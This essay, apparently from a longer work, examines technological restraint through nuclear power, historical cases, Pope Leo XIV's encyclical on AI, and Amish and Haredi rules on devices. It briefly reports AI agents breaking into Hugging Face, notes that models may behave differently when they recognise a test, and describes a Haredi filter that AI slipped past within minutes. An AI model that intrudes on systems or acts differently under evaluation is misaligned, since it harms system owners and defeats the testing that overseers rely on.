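Critics of restraint often point to nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Construction of a reactor in North Carolina began in 1978, and it was 2013 before anyone in the country started another that was later completed.

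American regulators kept adding safety requirements for nuclear plants, local protests delayed them, and electricity companies cancelled orders, but nobody made a single decision to stop. Other countries rejected nuclear power more directly. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, to close its plants.

Countries that do without nuclear power usually burn more coal or gas, and the smoke kills people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from resisting nuclear power at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates the loss for some countries at tens of billions of dollars a year, and says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

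People disagree about how much of this harm came from caution. In the 1970s, electricity use grew more slowly than companies had expected and high interest rates made large projects expensive, so some of the cancelled plants would probably have failed anyway. Korzekwa notes that French costs also rose after about 1970, though more gradually. The French state strongly supported nuclear power, so public opposition can hardly explain the whole increase. But companies usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them, as they had with reactors until about 1970. Regulations that stopped construction also stopped this learning, which kept reactors expensive and further discouraged construction.

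Germany is better evidence because its plants were already running, so construction costs are not a factor. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that closing them cost about $12 billion a year, mostly because of about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the risk of accidents, unless that risk was far greater than the record of German reactors suggests.

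Korzekwa blames part of the problem on incentives. Regulators are blamed for approving a nuclear plant that fails, but not for blocking one that would have saved lives. An AI regulator could have the same bias. People also draw crude lessons from accidents. Much of the public took the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as a reason to have no reactors at all, when it was a good reason to design them more carefully.

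### What the collections of cases show

AI Impacts and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas have both looked for cases like these more widely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. Heninger has finished three case studies, including one on a kind of geoengineering in which aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and one on challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

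| Case | Estimated value forgone | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but not for delay |

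Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms, and that a few scientists can have great influence early on. Geoengineering was nearly taboo among climate researchers until Paul Crutzen, a prominent one, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

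The estimates in the table are rough, and Korzekwa mainly doubts that the people who held back would have received the money. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. Geoengineering is a better example of temptation, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that a large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from a programme with direct costs of $1–10 billion. It also shows how restraint can sustain itself, since governments hold back for lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe, and opponents block the experiments that could provide it.

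Grace's list is longer and includes fracking, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, which went decades without human trials although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that economic pressure to build things is weaker than people assume. As further evidence, she cites the eleven years between Alexander Fleming's discovery of mould's effect on bacteria and the first serious attempt to make penicillin into a drug. This is good evidence that not every profitable invention appears at once, but weaker evidence about whether people can hold back an invention that companies are already spending fortunes to build.

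Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint and says many need much more study. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas (2022) reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than people at the time expected, but not good enough to provide a reliable plan for AI.

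In many of Maas's cases, people went without a technology for reasons other than danger. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and for thousands of years no weaver thought of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. Maas says that Americans gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping. Such cases are evidence against the idea that technology follows a fixed path, but the relevant ones for AI are those where people wanted the technology, could probably have had it, and declined because of the danger. Maas finds that only a few cases reflect genuine worries about risks, treaties or reputation.

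### Missing cases, and Japan's guns

Any list of abandoned technologies is incomplete. The weapons that states built are well known, but a weapon that an official cancelled in a memo may be recorded only in an archive. Maas therefore thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. He adds that when historians do learn of an abandoned project, they may assume it would never have worked, even if its makers gave it up for moral reasons.

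The collections are also biased in the other direction. Grace, Heninger and Maas went looking for restraint, so their lists can show that it is possible but not how likely it is. A list of 160 cases would be impressive if there had been only 200 technologies that people both wanted and feared, but not if there had been 5,000. To estimate the success rate, a historian would still have to start with the technologies that people at the time called dangerous, without knowing what became of them, and then count how many were held back.

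Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868. This is the most famous example, but it may not have been restraint. The story comes mainly from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and armies used them to win major battles. Perrin argued that the Japanese then chose to return to the sword, partly because warriors thought guns dishonourable.

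Later historians of Japan have rejected much of this. David Howell showed in 2009 that the shoguns licensed guns but did not ban them, and that farmers kept a great many to protect their crops from animals. Japan also fought almost no wars for two centuries, so its armies had little reason to improve their weapons. Japan's rulers quickly began to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853. The case is better evidence of what happens when demand for a technology is weak than of a society refusing one it badly wanted.

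### How AI compares

Restraint may last longer when few people are able to break it, others can see violations, demand for the technology is weak, and a substitute provides most of the benefit.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing | Biological weapons | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | No, many laboratories could try | Yes, mostly states | Yes, for now | Yes, for now |
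| Visible violations | Mostly, because scientists publish | Often only after a birth | No | Uncertain | Partly |
| Weak demand | No | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes | No |
| Substitutes | Some | Embryo testing | Nuclear weapons | Mirror molecules | For some uses |

Weak demand and good substitutes seem to matter most, though no feature is essential in every case. Heritable editing and biological weapons have both features, and restraint on each has lasted for years or decades despite a serious violation. The scientists who paused their experiments in 1974 badly wanted to do them, and they stopped for only seven months.

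Few actors can build frontier AI, which makes restraint easier, at least until cheaper training methods spread, but those actors are in more than one country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of the idea but don't reject it. That leaves some room for agreement between the two countries.

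Violations are harder to spot in AI than in nuclear power. Anyone can tell that a company is building a reactor, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, posed a similar problem because its buildings could pass for vaccine factories.

Demand is the biggest difference between these cases and AI. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long, uncertain programme with nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next. Grace replies that a system likely to destroy the world would be worthless to its makers too, so nobody has a reason to build one on purpose. This is true, but it only deters makers who know which system is dangerous. A company that thinks its next model will probably be safe and profitable has a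 strong reason to train it.

Existing models and systems built for one task could replace stronger AI for some uses, much as mirror molecules are useful without mirror bacteria. But the useful and dangerous abilities of a general-purpose model are much harder to separate. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 also fits poorly with Oehm's advice to draw lines early. A ban on superintelligence alone would allow companies to build systems just short of it, so a small mistake about where superintelligence begins could lead them to build it.

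Korzekwa also raises the problem of how much failure people can tolerate. A second nuclear plant roughly doubles the waste, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could threaten everyone, a rule that stopped nine companies out of ten might achieve very little. By that standard, restraint on both genome editing and biological weapons would have failed.

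Enforcement matters too. The voluntary pause of 1974 lasted only until scientists could agree on rules, and the rules lasted because grants depended on them. The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 has no comparable means of enforcement, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

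Many opponents of a long pause share Kurzweil's fear that only a police state could enforce one. Heninger answers that ordinary regulators brought American reactor building almost to a halt while the rest of the economy kept growing. He adds that most of his evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, so it is little help in judging whether AI could be stopped for a thousand. Most of the delays now under discussion are much shorter than 50 years, but AI developers, unlike reactor builders in 1978, are producing much better systems every few months.

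## Catholic teaching on slowing AI

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), published on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV defends "a slower pace in adopting AI", but only "at times". This is milder than the fifty-year stoppages that Heninger studied. The Catholic Church cannot inspect a data centre or fine a company, so the encyclical will slow AI only if it persuades some of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, or the politicians who want their votes.

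### What an encyclical is

An encyclical is a papal letter on faith or morals. Popes once addressed encyclicals mainly to bishops, but since 1963 they have often addressed those on social questions to everyone of good will. Popes have issued some two dozen major documents on social justice in 135 years, according to FBC News' *Pope Leo urges global action on AI in latest manifesto* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum* (1891) Leo XIII called for better conditions for industrial workers, and in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) John XXIII appealed for nuclear disarmament. Leo XIV signed his own encyclical on 15 May, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and, unusually, launched it in person, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

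An encyclical carries more authority than almost anything else a pope ordinarily writes, but it is not automatically infallible. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, asked Catholics to give religious assent to a pope's teaching even when he is not speaking infallibly. That duty is strongest for moral principles. In 1990 the Vatican's doctrinal office acknowledged that Church leaders' practical judgements about changing circumstances may have shortcomings.

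A Catholic hospital manager could therefore think that a new diagnostic tool should go into use this year, even if her bishop would rather wait, but she could not accept the encyclical and also hold that patients matter less once they are too ill to work. Leo makes a similar distinction in his address at the launch, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), when he says the Church does "not possess technical answers".

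### Guardini and the technocratic paradigm

Much of this teaching goes back to Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher. In the 1920s Guardini watched factories spread around Lake Como and mourned the older landscape. But he decided that people should take their place in the new world and shape it, because opposing it would not bring back the old one. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950) he argued that people had gained power over things but not over their own power. Hans Jonas later called for a "power over power" in almost the same words.

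Pope Francis, who once planned a doctoral thesis on Guardini, quoted that book several times in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. The encyclical describes the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating technical power and efficiency as the measure of everything. A sawmill owner can reasonably ask how to get more timber for less money, but the habit becomes harmful when people ask the same kind of question about schools, old age and politics and come to see any other question as sentimental. Francis thought this habit had become so dominant that people could hardly use technology as just a tool any more, but he believed they were still free to limit and direct it. In paragraph 114 he wrote that "we do need to slow down", while noting that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age.

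Efficiency often helps people, since a well-run vaccination campaign reaches more children. So the idea of a technocratic paradigm is most useful where efficiency has replaced the purpose it was meant to serve, as when a hospital judges its wards by how quickly they empty beds. Leo used the idea this way at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, on 25 September 2026. He complained that societies judge people by their efficiency and discard those they no longer consider productive, while applying the word "intelligence" to computers, as Arocho Esteves reports in *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* (2026).

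His remark about the name comes from an argument in *Antiqua et Nova* ("Old and New"), a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025 with Francis's approval. The note argues that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, because human thinking involves a body, relationships with other people and a search for truth. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the later encyclical has much more authority than the note because it carries the full authority of papal social teaching, while the note is a departmental document.

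Pope Leo told UNESCO that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*. Even if he is right, AI can do harm without being able to answer that question, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. *Antiqua et Nova* allows for such harm, saying in its discussion of weapons that researchers' concern about an "existential risk" deserves serious attention.

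### What Leo argues in the encyclical

Leo opens with two building projects from the Bible. In the story of Babel, people try to build a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to a ruined Jerusalem and gets its discouraged families to rebuild the walls, each family taking one section. In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo uses Babel to represent technology that serves power, efficiency and control, and Nehemiah to represent technology that people build together for everyone's good.

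Both stories are about building, so the encyclical does not begin from refusal. The comparison shows clearly what is wrong with leaving AI to a few companies, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to build a particular thing at all. Nehemiah knew what a wall was and that the city needed one, whereas a laboratory could consult every nation and still build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

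In paragraph 14, Leo rejects both "naïve enthusiasms" and "unfounded fears". This middle course, like secular versions of it, is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open whether fear of extinction is unfounded.

In paragraph 98, Leo gives a more specific reason for caution. He writes that people have only a limited understanding of AI systems because developers grow them more than they build them. Engineers write a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Nobody can yet read those numbers and work out everything the model will do. The pope and the industry agree on this point, since Dario Amodei has credited Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, with the comparison to growing.

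People use many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they were right to, because they could see what it did to patients. It is harder to rely on experience in place of understanding with AI models, because models that recognise a test may behave differently during it. Paragraph 98 is a good argument for more testing and research, and for going slowly where a mistake would be hard to undo.

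In paragraph 106, Leo writes that calling for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes slower adoption is "an exercise of responsible care for the human family", not opposition to progress. He also calls for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does its job.

Suppose a welfare office wants software to decide who gets disability benefits. The claimants did not choose the software, and many would struggle to appeal against its decisions. Nobody will know whether it wrongly rejects people with rare conditions until someone checks. Leo said at the launch that he had heard of algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security because of prejudiced data. An office that waits six months for an independent check is taking care of its claimants, and the delay ends when the check is finished.

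Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle also applies here. If the old system takes a year to decide a claim and the software takes a day, people suffer during the delay too. Paragraph 106 avoids the paradox because Leo includes the words "at times" and so does not claim that waiting is always the caring choice, but officials must work out for themselves when it is.

Leo turns in paragraph 107 to alignment. Even if engineers learn to make AI pursue exactly the values they intend, someone has to choose those values, and he argues that it is not enough for a few people to do so. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

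1. An AI system that millions of people use will spread whatever values its makers gave it.
2. If a few companies choose those values, everyone else lives with a morality they had no part in choosing.
3. The public should therefore be able to debate the values and hold them to "shared standards of social justice".
4. Public debate takes time, so politics must be able to slow things down, or the companies will have settled the matter before the debate is over.

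This is probably the encyclical's best argument for slowing AI, because it would still apply if there were no danger of extinction. Coxon made the related point that private companies should not decide alone. The argument is weakest at its third step, because public control can be worse than private control. China's rules, for example, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

Leo offers a partial answer in an August speech to Catholic politicians, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026). He wants local, national and international bodies to share the oversight, so that no single ideology or interest dictates the values. This follows subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger institutions should not take over what smaller ones can do well. Shared oversight would make an AI with one official morality less likely, though several levels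 of government can take a long time to agree.

In paragraph 110 Leo says that AI must be "disarmed". At the launch he admitted that the word was strong and said he chose it to get people's attention. He compared AI with nuclear energy, which should serve everyone, and said AI should be free of the thinking that makes it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He wants to end "armed" competition over AI, which includes the race between companies and states as well as actual weapons.

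The nuclear comparison is imperfect because inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb factory, whereas one customer can use an AI model to repair a security flaw and another can use the same model to exploit it. Disarming AI is easier to picture for autonomous weapons, which Leo described as practically impossible to govern. States could refuse to build those weapons and keep other kinds of AI, much as the Church accepts nuclear medicine and condemns nuclear bombs.

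Paragraphs 118 to 120 defend human limits as good, rather than as faults for technology to remove. Christians have long argued that people who cannot manage alone learn to rely on one another, and that much of love is caring for someone who is weak. A person who never fell ill, aged or failed might never learn patience.

The obvious reply is that spectacles and vaccines also remove limits, and the Church, which runs thousands of hospitals, can hardly object to medicine. It would help to separate limits that make an activity worthwhile from those that only hurt. A marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish, or a pupil who has a chatbot write her essay, misses the point of the activity. A child gains nothing comparable from having leukaemia.

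These paragraphs also affect the calculations about delay. Bostrom counts 1,400 years of youthful health as an enormous gain, so he treats every year of waiting as a large loss. Someone who thinks that ageing and dependence are part of a good life would value much of that gain less and could accept a longer delay, but she would have no reason to discount the cure that a sick child needs now.

### Slower adoption and a halt to frontier development

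Press coverage has sometimes made the encyclical sound more drastic than paragraph 106, where Leo asks for a "slower pace in adopting AI". Reuters' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* (2026) reported that he had urged governments to slow the *development* of AI systems. In September, *America* magazine reported that Leo had been talking about an "A.I. pause" long before that month's uproar (Wysocki, 2026, *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). Slower adoption is a smaller request than slower development or a pause, because a hospital can take three years to introduce a chatbot while the company that makes it trains three stronger models.

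Paragraph 107 gives the newspapers a better basis, since a government able to slow AI down could slow training as well as adoption. But having that power is different from using it to stop frontier development, and is closer to the tools for pacing AI that company employees asked for in July.

Leo's speeches since then differ slightly in emphasis. On 21 August he told the Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". A week later he sounded much more worried when he addressed administrative scientists, who study how governments run. In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (2026), he said that the speed of AI development makes people ask whether they will be able to control the machines in future, and whether humankind may become "a victim of its own inventions". He then quoted his own sentence about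 slower adoption, and complained that a few powerful companies hold these tools and that states struggle to regulate them. He did not use either speech, or the launch in May, to ask anyone to stop training stronger models.

By late September, Coxon had resigned, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. In *Experts*, Christian (2026) reports that two Catholic AI experts said the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding. On 28 September, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI.

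Pope Leo replied that people needed to sit down and talk about it. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said, according to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to look together at what was already happening and what might come. He did not propose a halt, although a journalist had given him an opening to do so.

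Leo also said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. His view resembles that of Daniel, the imagined columnist who took a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously and slept well. Leo rejected the idea that people had made up the concerns for financial or other gain. His opinion is not new evidence about the risk, because he is relying on the experts, but Catholics who hear the president call the danger a hoax can now weigh that against the pope's view.

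The Vatican's response is also moderate. It has set up a commission on AI, initially to coordinate how offices in Vatican City use the technology and to study its risks and benefits, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). The Vatican is therefore adopting AI while asking others to be careful with it, which is consistent with paragraph 106. Leo said he wanted to make sure AI never reaches a point where it could destroy humanity, and was "relatively optimistic" about that.

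A Catholic who wants a halt could still build a case from earlier teaching. In paragraph 186 of *Laudato Si'*, Francis discusses the precautionary principle and says people should halt or change a project if objective information suggests it may do serious and irreversible damage, even without indisputable proof. He adds that this reverses the burden of proof. Extinction is irreversible, and Leo accepts that the experts' concerns are real. If their warnings count as objective information, Francis's rule would apply to training a much stronger model.

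Francis's rule is hard to apply to AI risk, because personal estimates such as Hubinger's 10% are not the kind of environmental evidence he had in mind. The rule also permits changing a project instead of halting it, and better security or outside evaluators might be enough. Some Catholics have gone further than Pope Leo. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. His signature does not commit Leo to supporting one.

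### Too weak, too hostile or too vague

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the pope should have gone further. Acemoglu has told people to stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence", so he is probably not calling for a halt to prevent extinction. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and the economist Simon Johnson argue that a new technology does not automatically make workers better off. The effect depends on whether companies use it to replace people or to make them more useful, and governments can influence that choice, for example through taxes.

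By that reasoning, slower adoption is an incomplete answer. If a company is developing software to replace its call-centre staff, a two-year delay gives them two more years of wages, but they still lose their jobs. A subsidy for software that helps the same staff solve harder problems might do more for them. This is a serious objection to relying on slower adoption alone. It is a weaker objection to paragraph 107, because public debate about what AI is for can include whether it should replace people.

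Other critics find the encyclical too hostile to technology. Leo's references to Babel and disarmament may well give readers that impression, but at the launch he praised engineers working on technologies that could relieve "immense suffering" and said "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". The critics have a stronger case that the encyclical gives too little weight to the harm done by adopting technology slowly. A pope hears from people whom an algorithm has wronged, but a patient who dies because a hospital was slow to adopt a better scanner will probably never know that the delay was the reason.

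In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus made a related criticism of *Laudato Si'*, objecting that Francis had overlooked carbon pricing, which Nordhaus considered the most practical remedy for climate change. Popes are less qualified to design a market than to identify its faults.

Critics also say that *Magnifica Humanitas* is too vague to act on. Paragraph 106 calls for laws and independent oversight, but it does not specify which systems to delay, for how long, or what result should end the delay. People in the AI debate disagree most about these questions.

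Defenders usually reply that an encyclical supplies principles and leaves the details to others. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), for example, Leo XIII wrote that a wage should be enough to support a thrifty worker, but gave no figure. An American priest, John A. Ryan, calculated one in *A Living Wage* (1906) and later helped write Minnesota's minimum-wage law of 1913. The vague principle had become a law specific enough for an employer to break, but this took 22 years, and AI changes a great deal in less than two. If Catholics want paragraph 106 to affect the models of 2027, someone will have to turn it into specific rules much faster than Ryan did with *Rerum Novarum*.

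### What a non-believer can accept

Most of the encyclical's case for slowing AI does not depend on belief in God. The table lists the premises a reader would have to accept for each argument.

| Paragraphs | Argument | What a reader has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | Be careful with systems that their makers only partly understand | A factual claim that AI researchers also make |
| 106 | Slower adoption can be a way of caring for people | Those who introduce a technology owe something to the people it affects |
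| 107 | A few companies should not choose AI's values for everyone | People should have a say in the rules they live under |
| 110 | Competition should not make AI an instrument of domination | Domination is wrong, and rivals can stop racing |
| 118–120 | Human limits are partly good | A particular view of what makes a life go well |

An atheist could accept the first four rows without changing her mind about anything important. Her main doubt would probably be whether rivals can stop racing, and a devout Catholic may share that doubt.

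Leo's appeal to human dignity is harder for non-believers to accept, because he gives it a religious foundation. In the official Italian text of his UNESCO speech, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), he says that the future depends on respect for the inalienable dignity of every human being, "created in the image of God". Someone who does not believe in God needs another reason to think that people keep their worth when they can no longer work, and there are several. Immanuel Kant based dignity on people's capacity to reason and to choose how to act, and many people find it obvious that someone with dementia still matters.

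UNESCO faced the same difficulty in 1947, when it asked thinkers from many traditions about human rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights, "but on condition that no one asks us why". People can often make laws together on that basis. A Catholic and a humanist on a hospital board could both vote to delay a system that ranks patients by how productive they are, without discussing whether people are made in the image of God.

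This also partly answers Snell, who argued that no middle course on AI can be neutral between different accounts of the good life. Leo does not claim to be neutral, but people who reject his account of the good life can agree with many of his conclusions.

Catholics and humanists may stop agreeing when the technology works well. Suppose a care home gives its residents a chatbot, and a careful trial finds that they feel less lonely. A humanist who cares mainly about how the residents feel would probably be satisfied. A Catholic who accepts paragraphs 118 to 120 might still object that old people's dependence gives their families and neighbours a reason to visit, and that the visits are good for everyone involved. The humanist could accept this objection if the chatbot were causing people to visit less, which the home can check by counting visitors. If the visits continued and the Catholic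 still objected, they would be disagreeing about what the residents are owed, and another trial would not resolve that.

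## How religious communities decide which technologies to accept

A Catholic care home that is unsure whether to use a chatbot gets principles from Rome but has to make the decision itself. An Amish congregation has a procedure for such decisions, and its members have used it to decide about telephones, cars and bicycles for more than a century.

The Amish are a Christian group descended from the Anabaptists, radical Protestants of the sixteenth century. More than 300,000 of them lived in the United States and Canada in 2015. That year, the historian Nolt explained in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that they care less about whether a device saves time than about whether it lets people manage without one another. Each church district of roughly sixteen to twenty households decides for itself, so one district may allow what another forbids.

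### How an Amish district judges a new device

The rules are part of the Ordnung, an unwritten code that members promise to obey when they join the church. A new device usually goes through five stages.

1. Someone tries it, often because no rule covers it yet. Church leaders may allow it for a while before they raise the matter, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*
2. Other members watch what it does to that person's family and business. They also watch nearby districts and their non-Amish neighbours.
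3. People talk about it, mostly informally. A minister whom Peaceful Societies quotes said they try to find out how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church". The burden of proof is on whoever wants the change.
4. The members settle on a rule. They review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, although the bishop controls the agenda.
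5. They can revise the rule later. A New Order Amish bishop in Iowa recently lifted a ban on bicycles, as Swander (2025), in *Electric bicycles join horse-drawn buggies in Iowa Amish communities*, reports.

This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the trial is small, people look for mistakes, and they can still change course.

The telephone went through all five stages in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Zimmerman Umble, 2003) reports that fourteen telephone companies started there between 1898 and 1912, and that one advertisement promised that "to have a telephone is to live". Some Amish families put telephones in their homes. Gossip over the lines then caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their telephones together.

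The Amish thought that callers lost the silences, gestures and dress that give a conversation its context. Peaceful Societies (2007) summarises an account by the sociologist Donald Kraybill, who says the Amish do not consider using a telephone immoral. They object to having one at home, where it interrupts family life and lets unwanted callers in at any moment.

Telephones were still useful, so Amish families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. A farmer could call the vet from a booth, but incoming calls couldn't interrupt his dinner. The booths fit both parts of Jameson Wetmore's argument in *Amish Technology* (2007) that the Amish choose technologies that reinforce their values, and also ones that keep them visibly different from their neighbours.

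Businesses later moved their telephones closer to the workshop, and builders began carrying mobile phones in the early 1990s. Many districts tolerated this until the phones got cameras and internet access. Nolt visited districts in three states where members had since replaced their mobile phones with a bulky wireless telephone that cannot send texts or open a web page.

The Amish also limit some tools by choosing how to power them. Many workshops run their saws on compressed air, and one minister joked that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television that way. Inverters, which supply ordinary electricity from a diesel engine, worry them more because an inverter can power a television as easily as an adding machine. A chatbot is more like the inverter, since the same program that drafts an invoice will also chat about anything else.

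Some Amish are now trying AI. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, 2026) describes an Ohio father who used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine. Others in Holmes County use AI for contracts, emails and spreadsheets. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that none of the people interviewed had a smartphone, and that they went online through religious filters, almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, who is 19, said, "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff."

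A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Most districts are therefore at the first or second stage, and it is too early to say what the Amish have decided.

The Amish never aimed to avoid technology as such, so the blog Ethics Alarms (2026) misunderstands them when it calls them a cult without integrity about technology. But some workarounds do weaken the rules. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, researched an excavator by calling ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. His church had presumably approved the flip phone because it could not do such things.

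Private use is a bigger problem for the procedure, because the district cannot learn from a trial if members hide what they do. Neighbours can see a car in the yard but not what a man asks a chatbot. An Amish businessman who spoke to young people in 2014 warned that individuals are bad at making consistently good choices alone, and that internet phones cut them off from the judgement of others.

### The Sabbath and the filtered phone

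Every Sabbath, from sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, observant Jews avoid 39 kinds of work, including writing, building and lighting a fire. Orthodox rabbis apply these rules to modern devices, so phones and computers stay off. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority of the last century, forbade even microphones, according to a blog in The Times of Israel. The restrictions are lifted when someone's life is in danger.

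An observant Jew can use a laptop all week, leave it shut for the roughly 25 hours of the Sabbath and open it again, without having to decide whether laptops are good or bad. Because the whole community stops together, observant shopkeepers do not lose Saturday's customers to one another. The philosopher Abraham Joshua Heschel argued in *The Sabbath* (1951) that people need some independence from technical civilisation but do not have to renounce it.

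However, the Sabbath restrains people more than machines, so although it protects family time, it would hardly slow an AI laboratory. In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, the school of Shammai forbade a trapper to set nets on Friday if they would catch animals on Saturday. The school of Hillel allowed it, and later law generally followed Hillel. By that reasoning, an AI agent started on Friday afternoon might be allowed to work through the night, though a rabbi could find other objections.

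Haredi Jews, who are strictly Orthodox, add restrictions that last all week. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. According to Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the rabbis had wanted a total ban but settled for filters. Companies now sell "kosher" phones that filter the internet or have no browser.

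This compromise did not block access to AI. In early 2026, rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, learned that people could reach AI services by telephone, as Lewis Wengerd did. In Israel, a rabbis' committee can block numbers on kosher phones, but the United States has no equivalent, according to Israel National News. On 4 January, the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood and planned a communal fast against AI. (Hasidim are Haredi Jews who mostly follow hereditary leaders.) *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that their decision bound nobody else and that other Haredi groups mocked it.

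The leaders of individual Hasidic groups have made more definite rules:

| Group | Date | What its leaders decided |
|---|---|---|
| Karlin-Stolin | July 2025 | Teenagers may not use AI themselves, even with a parent present. Adults may look up specific, necessary information |
| Gur | February 2026 | Nobody may hold a conversation with AI, even for work. Supervised tools that only produce an output, such as an image, are allowed |
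| Satmar (one of two branches) | May 2026 | Members should keep away from any device that can reach AI, including kosher phones |

Gur's rule is the most interesting because it distinguishes between kinds of use. According to Israel National News, the rabbis complain in their letter that people have found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking to it. Like a saw that runs on compressed air, an image generator that cannot chat does one job, and it is hard to turn into a companion.

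Such limits are difficult to enforce with software. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim’s New, Liberal Friend*, describes a test in Bnei Brak, an Israeli city with a large Haredi population, on a computer with the strictest Haredi filter. The filter put instructions into the AI itself, but within minutes the AI was discussing sexual orientation and theologies without a God, and encouraging a supposed religious student to join the army. A Haredi man told Spiriton that several friends had removed their stricter filters because the filters made AI useless for work.

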